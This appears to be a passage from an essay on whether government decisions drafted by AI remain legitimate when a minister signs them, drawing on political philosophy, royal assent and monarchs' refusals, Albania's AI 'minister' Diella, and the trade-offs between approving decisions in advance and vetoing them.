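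A client who settles a lawsuit on a lawyer's advice is closer to the minister's position. The client may not be able to judge the legal argument, but can say how much risk is tolerable and whether an apology matters more than money. The client can also get a second opinion, sack the lawyer, or sue for negligence. We accept the decision as the client's own partly because of these protections, so the example doesn't show that a signature alone is enough.

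In December 2020 the US Congress passed a 5,593-page spending and pandemic relief bill within hours of receiving the text, so no member can have read it all. Few people concluded that the law was invalid, and members had good political reasons to pass it before the money ran out. But committee staff had negotiated each part, so somebody understood every provision and why it was there. Opponents and journalists could read the text in the following days, and Congress could repeal any provision it regretted. People could also divide up the reading of a sufficiently complex AI-written law, but even if each of them understood a few pages, there might be nobody who understood why the pages belonged together.

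Signatories can also add a reason of their own for relying on the system. A minister might say that the system's last 40 forecasts were more accurate than the department's, that a team outside the department checked them, and that the law allows a reversal within a year. Citizens can assess these claims. The third premise is therefore false of a minister who gives such an account and could have decided otherwise. If a minister signs everything and gives no account, the premise is true, unless formal assent has symbolic value in itself, as some defenders of constitutional monarchy have thought.

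Danaher would object that telling citizens a system is likely to reach better results still gives them no way to engage with its reasons. The disagreement is partly about respect, since it may be disrespectful both to coerce people for reasons they cannot examine and to give them a worse health service so that they can examine the reasons for it.

### Governments already rely on work they cannot check

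Danaher's and Lazar's opponents can reply that elected governments have always acted on expert work that ministers could not check. They can add that if this makes a decision illegitimate, few modern governments have ever acted legitimately. For example, a finance minister who raises taxes because of a growth forecast cannot rerun the model, and most voters could not follow it even if the treasury published it.

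Human officials are not very transparent either. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, argues that the law in the United States, Britain and elsewhere has never required anything close to full transparency from government. Much of the opacity is deliberate. American courts, for instance, generally let agencies choose whom to pursue because judges do not want to second-guess their priorities. Engstrom also warns that adding more duties to explain can paralyse governments that are already too cautious, and that well-funded interests use such duties more readily than ordinary people do.

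Landa and Pevnick (2019) add that a well-designed representative democracy is itself a way of putting particularly competent people in charge, and they think it escapes Estlund's objections. On this view, democracy is compatible with having a minister who knows more than the voters or hires people who do.

Danaher accepted that governments already defer to experts, but saw this as a compromise that we should escape if we could. Lazar's better answer is that an institution can explain its decisions without explaining how its officials' minds work. It can show what evidence an official used, which rule applied, whether similar people were treated similarly, and who had the authority to decide. He thought that governments could explain algorithmic decisions in the same way. Lazar thus concedes a good deal to the defenders of AI, since his answer implies that opacity alone does not distinguish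 a machine from a civil servant.

Approving an AI system's advice may still differ from approving a human expert's, because of who else can check the work. When government epidemiologists recommend closing schools, epidemiologists at universities can read their work and object in public. Voters who don't understand the modelling can still follow the dispute and notice which side has to retract its claims. If no human expert can understand an AI system's work, only other AI systems can competently criticise it, and they may share its mistakes.

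In 2016, Danaher considered giving every citizen an AI assistant to interpret the government's algorithms, an idea that is less speculative now. He objected that citizens would have to trust whoever built the assistants, and might end up deferring to the assistants as well. An opposition party or a parliamentary committee is in a stronger position than a lone citizen because it can choose a different supplier from the government's, hire people to test the system, and put any objections to the minister.

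An AI adviser is in some ways easier to question than a human one. Every member of a legislature could question it for hours, asking, for example, what would happen if inflation were two points higher. A chief economist would not have the patience for this. But an economist who misleads Parliament can lose their career, which gives MPs some reason to believe the answers. With an AI system, the nearest equivalent is to cancel the supplier's contract. That threat is credible if only one department uses the system and several companies could supply a replacement. If every department depends on it, ministers may be no freer to dismiss it than the warehouse workers in Danaher's example are to ignore the algorithm.

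Whether people could take the work back from AI matters most for sign-off. A treasury can replace forecasters it sacks, but if its officials have not drafted a budget for 15 years, it has nobody to hire who can, and a minister who refuses to sign the AI system's draft leaves the country with no budget. The minister can still legally refuse, but lacks the practical freedom that makes a signature meaningful. These differences depend on how governments buy and use AI, so they could appear with a fairly simple system and be absent with a very advanced one.

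### A budget that nobody can explain

Suppose a finance minister asks an AI system to write the next budget for a government that spends £1 trillion a year, and it produces 6,000 lines of spending and taxation. Forecasters outside the treasury expect this budget to leave 100,000 fewer people unemployed than the best draft by human officials, while borrowing £8 billion less. The officials confirm that the sums are right and that every line is lawful. They can say what each line does, but they cannot explain why the combination works so well. Whenever they change something, such as restoring £400 million for road repairs, the forecast gets worse for reasons they cannot trace. The minister signs the budget and Parliament passes it.

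Someone who cares only about results would call the budget legitimate if it delivers what the forecasters expect, whether or not the minister signed it. Nobody can know on the day of the vote whether it will. The judgement also depends on treating unemployment and borrowing as the results that matter, and a pensioner who waits longer for a hip replacement may disagree.

According to a theory of authorisation, the budget is legitimate because an elected government proposed it and an elected parliament passed it. Its legitimacy comes almost entirely from the signature and the vote, and the officials' puzzlement is a practical worry. This assumes that the minister and the MPs could have chosen otherwise, which they could because the human draft was ready.

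Estlund's argument leads to the same conclusion for this budget, but it would lead to a different one if the constitution required the minister to sign whichever draft scored best. The system would then have final authority because of its expertise, and the government would need a justification for that rule which all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens who suspect a bias that the scores do not capture could reasonably reject that justification.

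Danaher's argument counts against the budget's legitimacy, because "it lowers unemployment" is the kind of general rationale he thought inadequate. If the minister approved the budget, the country would be giving up some legitimacy in exchange for 100,000 jobs. Danaher would not necessarily have wanted the minister to reject it, because he weighed the loss of comprehension against better results and fairer procedures, and doubted that resisting such systems was desirable overall.

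Lazar would want to know more. The treasury could publish the aims it gave the system, the data, the tests, and who approved each of them. It could also show whether a slightly different growth forecast would have produced a completely different budget, which would be alarming. Good answers would make the budget more legitimate, but not fully legitimate. Lazar compared relying on opaque systems to living by a horoscope. Someone who follows an astrologer's advice and happens to do well is still less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and knows why.

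He accepted that a patient may prefer a mysterious treatment that works better to a well-understood one. In medicine, however, researchers can run randomised trials, and patients usually share their doctors' aims and have good reason to trust them. A country passes one budget a year and cannot test it by giving half its citizens a different one. The forecasters' models cannot replace a trial, because the AI system may have found a plan that exploits a flaw in them.

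The account by Beckman and his co-authors applies less well to the budget, because they were writing about officials and judges who carry out the legislature's aims. On their account, the problem would begin later, when a council cuts a disabled man's home care to stay within the new limits. He would be entitled to a reason that applies to his case, and to an appeal that does not rely on another opaque system.

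What the minister tells Parliament matters a great deal. A minister who claims to have designed a sound budget is misleading it. One who says, "We cannot explain why this works, and the best budget we can explain would lose 100,000 jobs and cost £8 billion", has given MPs a choice that they and the voters can understand. MPs might reasonably choose the budget they can explain. If they choose the other one, they have at least decided for themselves to accept a budget they don't understand.

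That defence depends on the human draft. Without it, nobody could say what MPs would give up by insisting on a budget they understand, and their only alternative to the AI system's budget would be no budget at all. To keep the choice open, a treasury has to go on paying officials to write budgets that it expects to reject.

### Does a human signature make the public more accepting?

Surveys and experiments can show whether people regard a decision as legitimate. Engel distinguishes this descriptive legitimacy from prescriptive legitimacy, which concerns whether people have a duty to obey. The philosophical argument is about prescriptive legitimacy.

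People seem to prefer decisions that involve a human to those left entirely to a machine. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an experiment that Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran in Germany in 2020. Participants consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, and rated AI higher when it supported human decision-makers. In a survey experiment with 932 Finnish civil servants, human involvement also considerably improved their view of a decision's legitimacy.

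Adding AI to a human decision appears to reduce its perceived legitimacy only slightly. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Participants thought politicians took slightly better account of citizens' views when they decided without AI. Their ratings of how fair and open the process was, and of how good the result would be, did not detectably differ. Describing energy supply as a matter of national security made no significant difference. This tolerance is a little surprising, because only about 15% of Germans in a representative survey that Lünich and colleagues cite favoured using AI in political decisions at all.

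The results of earlier studies of fairness conflict. Lünich and colleagues mention one in which people thought that, for complex tasks, humans and algorithms together were fairer than either alone, and another in which people preferred humans alone.

In all of these comparisons, "human involvement" means more than a signature. Participants who read that politicians decide with the help of AI probably imagine them weighing its advice and sometimes rejecting it, so the results do not show how people would feel about a minister who approves whatever the system proposes.

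Good results may also sway people more than oversight does. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), participants who read about the tangible benefits of AI in routine government work trusted the government more than those who read about purely human administration (average scores of 3.71 and 3.21). The experiment also found that the government's use of AI weakened people's sense of control. In two German studies of policing and health care, with more than 3,000 participants in total, people gave up transparency for small gains in effectiveness.

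A laboratory experiment by Engel and his colleagues may help explain this. Participants earned money and paid 30% of it in tax, which went to one or more of ten organisations. They could pay for a say in which ones, and when they had more influence, they were willing to pay more and evaded less tax. But most of them expected the others to choose organisations they liked too. The researchers concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred.

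Even overwhelming public acceptance would not settle whether a decision is legitimate. People may accept a decision because they misunderstand how the government made it. If a department prints a minister's name on 200,000 letters a day and complaints fall, the decisions are no better founded than before, and some recipients now wrongly believe that somebody considered their case. People can also reject a system that treats them more fairly than officials did. A more useful experiment would tell half the participants that the minister signs every recommendation without reading it, and measure how much of the extra acceptance remains.

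## Royal assent and the case for and against ceremonial approval

In Britain, a bill passed by both Houses of Parliament becomes law only when the monarch approves it. This approval has been ceremonial for about three centuries, and the monarch always gives it. If such approval is still useful, a minister who signs whatever an AI system proposes may also be doing something useful.

### Dignified and efficient government

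The best-known defence of such ceremony comes from the journalist Walter Bagehot, in *The English Constitution* (1867). He divided government into "dignified" parts, which win people's loyalty, and "efficient" parts, which do the ruling. Queen Victoria headed the dignified part, and the efficient part was the cabinet, a committee of ministers that the House of Commons in effect chose and could remove. He argued that the dignified parts were useful, though some practical people called them useless, because a government has to gain authority before it can use any.

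Bagehot thought a queen could win loyalty that a committee could not, because people can picture one person acting but find parties and assemblies hard to follow. He also thought most of the public could not grasp what a constitution was, but his argument does not depend on that. Few people today could explain how a government department reaches a decision, let alone how an AI system does, and a familiar name on the decision may help them accept it.

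But he did not think the Queen's value lay in signing papers. Much of what she signed was routine work that any clerk could have done. George III used to read one class of documents before signing them, until Lord Thurlow told him it was nonsense to look at them because he could not understand them. Victoria fell thousands of signatures behind on army commissions, and some men received theirs years after leaving the service. A minister who had to sign 200,000 AI decisions a day would also fall behind or sign without understanding them.

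What mattered more to Bagehot was the monarch's access to ministers. He listed three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. A king who disliked a policy would not block it, but he could remind the minister that something similar had failed 14 years earlier. Ministers come and go while a monarch may reign for decades, so the warning could carry weight. (Bagehot did not expect most monarchs to be good at this. He thought they would usually have ordinary ability or less.)

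Victoria set out what being consulted involved in a memorandum that Lord John Russell read to the Commons in 1852. She required the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, to state clearly what he proposed, to send her drafts in time for her to read them, and not to alter a measure once she had approved it. A minister who approves an AI system's work has good reason to ask for the same things. The ban on later changes would be especially useful, since a developer can update a system the day after the minister signs.

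### How a veto became a formality

William III refused his assent to five public bills between 1692 and 1696. Queen Anne refused one, a bill on the Scottish militia, in 1708, and the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and guide to the Proceedings* records no refusal since. Hazell, Krunke and colleagues, in *Constitutional Functions of the Monarchy*, point out that Anne was following her ministers' advice, so even the last refusal did not defy the government.

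Monarchs stopped refusing assent to bills because they came to depend on ministers who could command a majority in the Commons, though no statute took the power away. A monarch who rejected those ministers' bills risked losing the ministers and having nobody to replace them. Bagehot wrote that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her. George V later came close to refusing assent to the Irish Home Rule Bill in 1914, but his ministers talked him out of it. By then no monarch had refused assent for two centuries, which was itself a reason not to do so.

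Like royal assent, human sign-off on an AI system's proposals could become ceremonial without anyone deciding that it should. A minister might reject a tenth of the proposals in the first year and only two or three proposals in the fifth, and by the fifteenth year a refusal might seem scandalous.

According to the Open University's *What is Royal Assent?*, the monarch now signs letters patent, a formal document announcing that he has agreed, instead of the bill itself. A clerk then writes "Le Roy le veult" (the King wills it) on the Act. The National Archives' *Original Acts of Parliament and Royal Assent* also gives a phrase for refusing, "Le Roy s'avisera" (the King will take advice).

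Scholars disagree about whether royal assent still provides any check. Robert Blackburn regards assent as a certificate that the bill has gone through the proper procedure. Rodney Brazier has argued that a monarch might still refuse a bill that would subvert democracy, though he accepts that such a bill would be very hard to define. Robert Hazell thinks it inconceivable that a monarch would refuse today, except on ministers' advice.

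That exception could matter, because someone might still want to use a power that has gone unused for 300 years, and that person may not be its formal holder. In January 2019 the Daily Telegraph reported that ministers were considering asking the Queen to refuse assent to backbench bills designed to frustrate Brexit, though they never did.

### Monarchs who refused

On 29 March 1990 the Belgian parliament passed a bill that partly legalised abortion. King Baudouin, a devout Catholic, wrote to the prime minister, Wilfried Martens, that his conscience would not let him sign it. He added that he did not want to obstruct democracy, and asked the government and parliament to find a legal solution. On 3 April the ministers declared him unable to reign, a step Belgium had previously taken only when Leopold III was a German prisoner in the Second World War. They then signed the law themselves. Parliament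 restored Baudouin's powers two days later.

Lucas Prakke, in *Swamping the Lords, Packing the Court, Sacking the King*, asked what good King Baudouin's refusal to sign Belgium's abortion law did the unborn, since the law passed anyway. The main effect was worldwide publicity for the king's objection. But Prakke also rejected the lawyer's reply that a king with no legal responsibility need not consult his conscience. Baudouin felt that signing would make him partly responsible, and Queen Juliana of the Netherlands once told her prime minister much the same. Prakke thought anyone in their position would feel this way, because the law could not take effect without their signature. An official who signs deportation orders made by AI may well feel partly responsible too, even if told that the signature is only a formality.

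Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg fared worse when he refused in 2008, also on Catholic grounds, to sign a bill legalising euthanasia. Luc Heuschling, who wrote the chapter's section on Luxembourg for Hazell and colleagues, writes that Henri did not make clear at the time whether he wanted to stop the law or only to keep his name off it. The government offered to let him sign and publish his moral objections, but he declined. In a poll taken just after the news broke, 36% supported a republic and 31% wanted him to abdicate. In March 2009 parliament amended the constitution to remove the grand duke's power to approve laws, leaving him only the duty to promulgate them.

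Heuschling's comparison of cases suggests that a ceremonial power can survive being used. In Belgium, Martens announced a constitutional amendment to prevent another refusal, but politicians soon forgot about it. In the Netherlands in 1972, Queen Juliana resisted a bill limiting membership of the royal house, and the government dropped it. None of the three monarchs in the comparison lost the throne over a refusal. Heuschling concludes that refusing is much less risky for a monarch than people assume, and that the real danger is to democracy.

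These refusals show that a ceremonial signatory can still cause trouble. They are little evidence that ceremony catches mistakes, because neither case involved one. Baudouin and Henri understood the bills and disagreed with them.

### German presidents and the constitution

Germany's president also has a mostly ceremonial job that includes signing laws. The Bundestag's *Materielles Prüfungsrecht des Bundespräsidenten* (2022) sets out the prevailing view that the president must check that parliament passed the law properly and that its content does not obviously conflict with the constitution, which makes him more than a "state notary".

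In October 2006 President Horst Köhler refused to sign a law that would have partly privatised air traffic control. The law had passed by a wide majority, with opposition support. According to DW's *Köhler Halts Privatization*, he held that the constitution required the federal government to keep control of public security. In December he refused a consumer information law because it placed duties on local governments that he thought the constitution did not allow. His letters to parliament, in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Neuregelung der Flugsicherung* (2006) and *Gesetz zur Neuregelung des Rechts der Verbraucherinformation* (2006), show that he had the first law for more than four months and the second for about two before refusing them.

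These were the seventh and eighth such refusals since 1949. Parliament usually has a way to respond. It amended the constitution after President Richard von Weizsäcker refused an earlier air traffic control law in 1991, and it passed a corrected version of the consumer law in 2007. In 2020 President Frank-Walter Steinmeier delayed signing a law against online hate crime until parliament had corrected it.

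Köhler's critics accused him of doing the constitutional court's job, DW reported at the time. His predecessor, Johannes Rau, had signed laws he had doubts about and left the court to decide. But the German power has remained in use without halting government, probably because the president asks a narrow legal question and has lawyers who can answer it.

A minister who signs off on AI decisions could work in a similar way. The minister would refuse to sign an AI system's pension reform if it went beyond the statute or if the department had skipped a legally required test, but would not have to judge whether the reform was wise. Almost every signature would still be a formality, but the minister would at least be able to check the grounds for the few refusals.

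### Influence without refusal

King's Consent is a separate procedure from royal assent. According to the UK Parliament's *The process*, part of a Commons committee's report on King's Consent, a bill needs it if it affects the royal prerogative (the powers that legally belong to the Crown) or the Crown's hereditary revenues, personal property or personal interests. Parliament needs the consent before it can complete its work on the bill, and the department in charge must write to the palace at least 14 days before introducing the bill.

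Buckingham Palace describes the monarch's role as purely formal and says that the monarch always consents when the government asks. Even without refusals, the procedure may influence legislation. In 2021 the Guardian reported on documents about a 1973 companies bill that would have made it easier to find out who owned shares. The Queen's lawyer had advance notice of the bill and agreed with the trade department on an exemption for heads of state. The exemption helped keep the Queen's shareholdings private until at least 2011.

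When Charles was Prince of Wales, bills affecting his estate, the Duchy of Cornwall, needed his consent. He wrote to the prime minister, John Major, about a plan to let leaseholders buy their homes. Ministers reluctantly exempted his tenants after an official advised them to avoid "a major row with the Prince of Wales". The palace denies that the monarch has ever blocked legislation. That may be true, because someone who can get a bill changed in draft does not need to block it.

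Governments have also used the procedure to block bills. In 1999 ministers advised the Queen to withhold consent from a backbencher's bill that would have given Parliament, instead of the government, the power to authorise military strikes on Iraq. Without her consent, the Commons could not debate the bill.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a system recommends 12 hospitals to close, and the minister's office receives the list a fortnight before the minister has to sign it. An adviser could ask the developers to adjust a setting so that a hospital in the minister's constituency drops off the list. The public would see only that the minister had signed what the system recommended. A department could guard against this by publishing the system's first recommendation, the version the minister signed, and every message between the office and the developers.

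Bagehot would have disliked that remedy. He thought royal influence worked only in private, and wrote that "We must not let in daylight upon magic."

### What a ceremonial signature could add

The simplest argument for keeping ceremonial sign-off over AI decisions is continuity. Statutes, courts and contracts already treat a minister's signature as the moment a decision takes effect, so keeping it avoids the need to rewrite laws and contracts. Bagehot thought ceremony was especially valuable during a change of regime, because people keep obeying a familiar authority while they get used to the new one.

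A signature requirement can also make decisions public. If an AI system could change benefit rates whenever its forecast changed, claimants might learn of a cut only when their payments fell. If a minister must first sign an order and the department must publish it, journalists and opposition parties can read a dated, signed text before the change takes effect. Norway does something similar with its most important decisions. Ministers settle them at their own meetings, but the decisions take legal effect only in a council with the king, which meets at the palace at 11 o'clock on Fridays. The king adds no judgement of his own, but the meeting makes clear when a proposal has become a decision.

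A government could get most of this by requiring departments to publish each AI decision before it takes effect. The signature adds only a person who will be held responsible if the published text is false.

A dormant reserve power would be harder to replace. On 23 February 1981 armed civil guards stormed the Spanish parliament and took the government and all 350 deputies hostage. The plotters claimed to be acting for King Juan Carlos. The king spent the evening telephoning the army's regional commanders to tell them he opposed the coup, and at 1.15 in the morning he said so on television. The occupation ended at midday. The king had this authority because the officers already regarded him as their commander, and nobody could have created it in one night.

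On this argument, a minister should go on signing AI decisions for years without refusing any, so that everyone recognises the refusal when the system one day proposes something monstrous. The Spanish case supports this but also shows two weaknesses. One of the commanders, Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, said later that he would have attacked parliament if the king had ordered him to, so the outcome depended on what one man, the king, wanted. And the king's word counted because soldiers obeyed it. If an AI system makes payments directly, and nobody designed it to wait for a signature, a minister who refuses to sign will not stop the payments.

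The time and effort of approval also limit the case for ceremony. A monarch can approve a few dozen Acts a year with little trouble, and a minister could do the same for budgets and major reforms. Routine decisions are far more numerous, so Victoria's army commissions are a better comparison for them.

### Humanwashing

The main argument against ceremonial sign-off is that it hides who rules, though Bagehot praised the monarchy for doing so. He called it a "disguise" that let the country's real rulers change without "heedless people" noticing, and thought the masses would be alarmed to learn how close they were to electing their government.

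*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes the modern version of the complaint. Much as greenwashing makes a product sound better for the environment than it is, humanwashing uses phrases such as "human in the loop" to present an AI system in the best light while keeping quiet about its drawbacks.

One objection to the phrase "human in the loop" is that it misdescribes automated government decisions. It suits a person operating a robot remotely, who receives information from the robot's sensors and sends instructions to its motors. A system that decides visa applications has no such circuit. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed, so a department can use a phrase that suggests control to describe an official who merely receives a copy of the decision.

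The law can reward ceremonial approval, since some rights under the EU's data protection rules apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues build on Green's finding that oversight policies make faulty tools look legitimate. They suggest asking what effect the human has on the decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. If the human has no evident effect, they call the arrangement probable humanwashing.

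A ceremonial signature fails that test by definition, since it never changes a decision. But the test doesn't cover whether anyone claims that the signature changes decisions. The UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* page states that assent "is regarded today as a formality", so nobody who reads it will think the king has checked the bill. A department could be just as frank by printing "The minister signed this decision but did not review it" at the foot of its letters.

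That would be honest, but the signature would probably lose most of its power to reassure. Bagehot thought people revered the monarchy because it was old, and that nobody could create the same feeling for a new office. He mocked the Abbé Sieyès for trying to invent a figurehead for France, a "grand elector", a post Napoleon refused because he did not want to grow fat in idleness. A minister whose job was to sign AI decisions would also hold a new office, and elected politicians' standing depends on the public belief that they make decisions.

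Concern about accuracy is a weaker objection to ceremonial approval. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The loss was greatest in decision tasks and where the AI outperformed the people. A ceremonial signatory cannot cause that loss because they do not change the decision. If the system is better than the officials, openly ceremonial approval may produce better decisions than a half-hearted review, although neither gives citizens reasons they could assess.

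A greater danger is that other people stop checking. Bagehot warned that Parliament would not find a government itself as long as it thought that was the sovereign's job. MPs who see a minister's name under every AI decision may similarly assume that the minister has checked it, and ask fewer questions than if the AI had signed it.

### Why a minister is not like a monarch

Royal assent does little harm, and the ceremony hides very little that matters, because the king approves what an elected Parliament has passed. Parliament makes the real decision. If voters hate the result, they can remove the MPs who voted for it, and the next Parliament can repeal it.

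Ceremonial sign-off over AI reverses the roles in royal assent. The elected minister becomes the figurehead, and an AI system that nobody elected does the work of governing. Voters can throw the minister out, but the next minister will sign the same recommendations. Bagehot admired cabinet government because a cabinet that governed badly would lose office. An AI system that governs badly will continue to do so unless elected politicians are able and willing to replace it or change its aims.

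The British example therefore supports ceremonial signatures only where elected people control the system in some other way. The signature is then a harmless and sometimes useful formality, but without that control it makes an unelected system look like an elected government.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has tried the opposite arrangement, in which a machine is the figurehead and a human holds the legal power. The machine, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's language models. By mid-2025 Diella had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, although the portal's existing software still produced them.

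In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet, the "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence". It had an animated face, the voice of an actress and traditional dress. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them "100% free of corruption". The president's decree was more modest, and only gave Rama himself legal responsibility for setting up and running the virtual minister.

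On 18 September Rama played parliament a video in which Diella said it was there to help people, not to replace them. Opposition MPs protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate on the new government's programme. Gazment Bardhi, who led the opposition Democratic Party's MPs, called Diella a "virtual façade" for government theft. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for members of parliament.

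In December 2025 a court placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged the agency's tenders. The allegations concerned the agency's contracts, not decisions by Diella, but they exposed the weak point in Rama's promise. Even if a program can't take bribes, the people who build it, write its criteria and choose its data can, and presenting it as a minister with a cartoon face draws attention away from them.

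Thirty-nine Democratic Party MPs asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella, arguing that the government had created a ministerial post with no basis in the constitution or the law. The court ruled on 8 October 2026 that using AI cannot change the constitutional order, or create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

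The court then rejected the challenge by a majority. It found that the disputed provisions had no independent constitutional effect that it could review, that the MPs had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state, and that the case did not concern a particular constitutional office-holder whose appointment it could examine. These findings suggest that the challenge failed because Diella was not legally a minister. In the court's view, AI could not bring about the transfer of power to which the MPs objected.

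This principle helps anyone who loses a tender, because they can insist that a human official answer for the decision, and the government cannot reply that Diella made it. But it governs only who legally holds power. If an official keeps the authority to award contracts but always signs for the bidder that the system ranks first, no public power has been transferred, and the court's statement gives the losing bidder no obvious ground for complaint. British law likewise leaves the power of royal assent with the monarch rather than the cabinet, but no monarch has refused a bill since 1708.

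## Approving decisions in advance compared with vetoing or stopping them

A bill cannot become law without royal assent, even though assent has become ceremonial. Many other government decisions take effect unless someone objects. The difference matters most when the person in charge is busy, ill or overwhelmed, so it helps to define each kind of human control by what happens if that person does nothing.

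Under affirmative approval, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. If the official who approves housing grants goes on holiday, the grants stop. With a veto, the official can still refuse a grant, but each decision takes effect unless they block or reverse it, so every grant goes through while they are away. Someone with stop authority can halt the whole system, which otherwise keeps running.

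### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose an agency's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Officials have time to examine 2% of the decisions, which they pick at random, and they recognise 60% of the harmful ones they see. For simplicity, assume they never reject a good decision.

The officials examine 200 decisions. On average, two of these are harmful, and the officials recognise 1.2 of them. If they hold a veto, they block those 1.2, and the other 98.8 harmful decisions take effect. All 9,900 good decisions go ahead on time.

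Under strict approval, a decision takes effect only after someone examines and approves it. The officials approve 198 good decisions and, by mistake, an average of 0.8 harmful ones. But another 9,702 good decisions and 98 harmful ones have to wait because nobody has examined them.

Strict approval therefore delays 99 good decisions for each additional harmful one it keeps from taking effect. On these figures, it is the better rule only if one harmful decision does more damage than 99 delays. That may well be true of detention orders, but it is very unlikely to be true of parking permits.

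The delays also get longer, because the queue grows by 9,800 decisions a day. After 20 working days it contains 196,000, which would take the officials nearly four years to examine. Long before then, applicants will have complained to their MPs and managers will have set targets. Without more staff, the officials can meet those targets only by signing decisions they have not read.

If officials examine 200 decisions a day and sign the other 9,800 unread, 98.8 harmful decisions take effect, as many as under the veto. The only difference is that the files show a person approving nearly all the day's decisions. An openly declared veto would protect the public just as well, without making officials answer for 9,800 decisions a day that they had not read.

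### Two defaults in the British Parliament

British ministers make a great deal of law through statutory instruments, under powers that Acts of Parliament give them. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, describes the two main ways Parliament controls these instruments. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must usually approve a draft before the minister can sign it into law. Under the negative procedure, the minister usually signs first, and the instrument stays in force unless either House votes to annul it within 40 days.

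Parliament almost never rejects an instrument under either procedure. The committee cites a count by the Hansard Society, a research body, of 16 rejections among more than 169,000 instruments since 1950, 11 by the Commons and five by the Lords. That is about one in 10,000, but many of those instruments never came before Parliament. If only a little over a third did, as in the years before 2015, the rejection rate among those would be about one in 4,000.

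The Commons last rejected an instrument in 1979, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation*. A written answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, lists two affirmative instruments and one negative instrument that the Lords had rejected outright by then. Rejection is clearly rare even when approval is required, but there are too few cases to tell whether requiring approval makes rejection more likely.

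One reason is that Parliament can almost never amend an instrument, so members who dislike one paragraph must reject all of it or let it pass. Another is that a government normally has a majority in the Commons. The committee concluded that without a real risk of defeat Parliament was doing "little more than rubber-stamping". Affirmative approval does give ministers a chance to withdraw a draft and correct it after hearing the debate, and a count of rejections would not include those corrections.

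The default more clearly affects who must find time for a debate. Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, counted 904 instruments under the usual form of the negative procedure in the 2019–21 session, or 65% of all those laid before Parliament. An MP who objects to one needs a debate, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. MPs tabled motions against 13 of these instruments, and the Commons debated eight, five of them after the 40 days allowed for annulment had run out. Debates were similarly rare in the 1994–95 session, when 1,210 instruments were open to annulment and Hansard (1996) records debates on four motions against them in the Lords and six in the Commons.

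A veto is weak if its holder needs help from the people whose decisions they might block. An official overseeing an AI system would have a weak veto if they had to ask the team running it for the case files and the team could take six weeks to reply.

The affirmative procedure has the opposite fault, because it makes members spend time on instruments nobody objects to. Vangimalla and West found that the median Commons debate under the affirmative procedure lasted 20 minutes, and 37 of these debates lasted ten minutes or less. Debates on negative instruments, which somebody had chosen to contest, lasted a median of 70 minutes. The gap suggests that members do more with their time when they can choose where to spend it, but it does not show that the negative procedure makes people more careful, because contested instruments are more controversial.

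Parliament has tried to combine the two. Under a 2018 law on leaving the EU, a committee in each House reviewed the instruments that ministers proposed to make under the negative procedure, and could recommend the affirmative procedure instead. By mid-November 2018, the Lords committee had examined 61 and recommended moving six, while the Commons committee had examined 68 and recommended moving 11. The government could refuse these recommendations but had not yet done so.

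An agency could sort AI decisions in the same way, letting most take effect subject to a veto and holding back the riskiest tenth until someone approves them. In the example above, that would mean approving 1,000 decisions a day, which would take about 12 people at five minutes per decision.

A less promising compromise is to require approval only the first time a minister uses a power. The committee objected that a later use might be far more significant than the first. An agency that reviewed an AI system's first few hundred decisions and then relied on a veto could have the same problem, since the unusual cases may come later.

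Using a veto can also put the veto itself at risk. In 2015 the Lords voted to delay an instrument cutting tax credits until the government had a plan to protect the people affected, and the government eventually dropped the cuts. But it also commissioned a review, which recommended letting the Commons overrule the Lords on such instruments. Likewise, if an official blocks a decision that a minister wanted, the next version of the system may not include a veto.

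### What Congress tried

The US Congress three times changed the default for decisions on whether to let a person stay in the country when the law called for deportation. The Supreme Court traced the history in a 1983 judgment. Under a 1924 law, such a person could stay only if Congress passed a private bill, a law about that one person, and members came to find the work intolerable. In 1940 Congress let the attorney general suspend a deportation unless both Houses objected. In 1948 it required both Houses to approve each suspension, which was almost as burdensome as passing private bills. Congress then adopted a veto that either House could use alone.

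The same queue formed in a legislature as in the 10,000-decision example, though with far fewer cases. Members who had to approve each person soon preferred a rule that did not require them to act.

The U.S. Supreme Court's judgment in *INS v. Chadha* concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport who had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation. In December 1975 a member of the House told colleagues that a committee had reviewed 340 cases and thought that Chadha and five others did not meet the legal test, which was mainly about hardship. The House voted to block all six suspensions four days after the member had introduced the resolution, and members had no printed copy of it.

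The court struck down the one-House veto. It reasoned that the vote had changed Chadha's legal rights as a new law would, so both Houses had to pass the measure and give the president the chance to reject it. Justice White, dissenting, thought the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 similar provisions.

That reasoning depends on the US Constitution, but the facts are instructive in other countries too. A veto is itself a decision about a person, and a busy official can veto as carelessly as approve. If an official can cancel an AI system's grant of a visa with one click, the applicant needs reasons and an appeal just as much as if the system had refused the visa.

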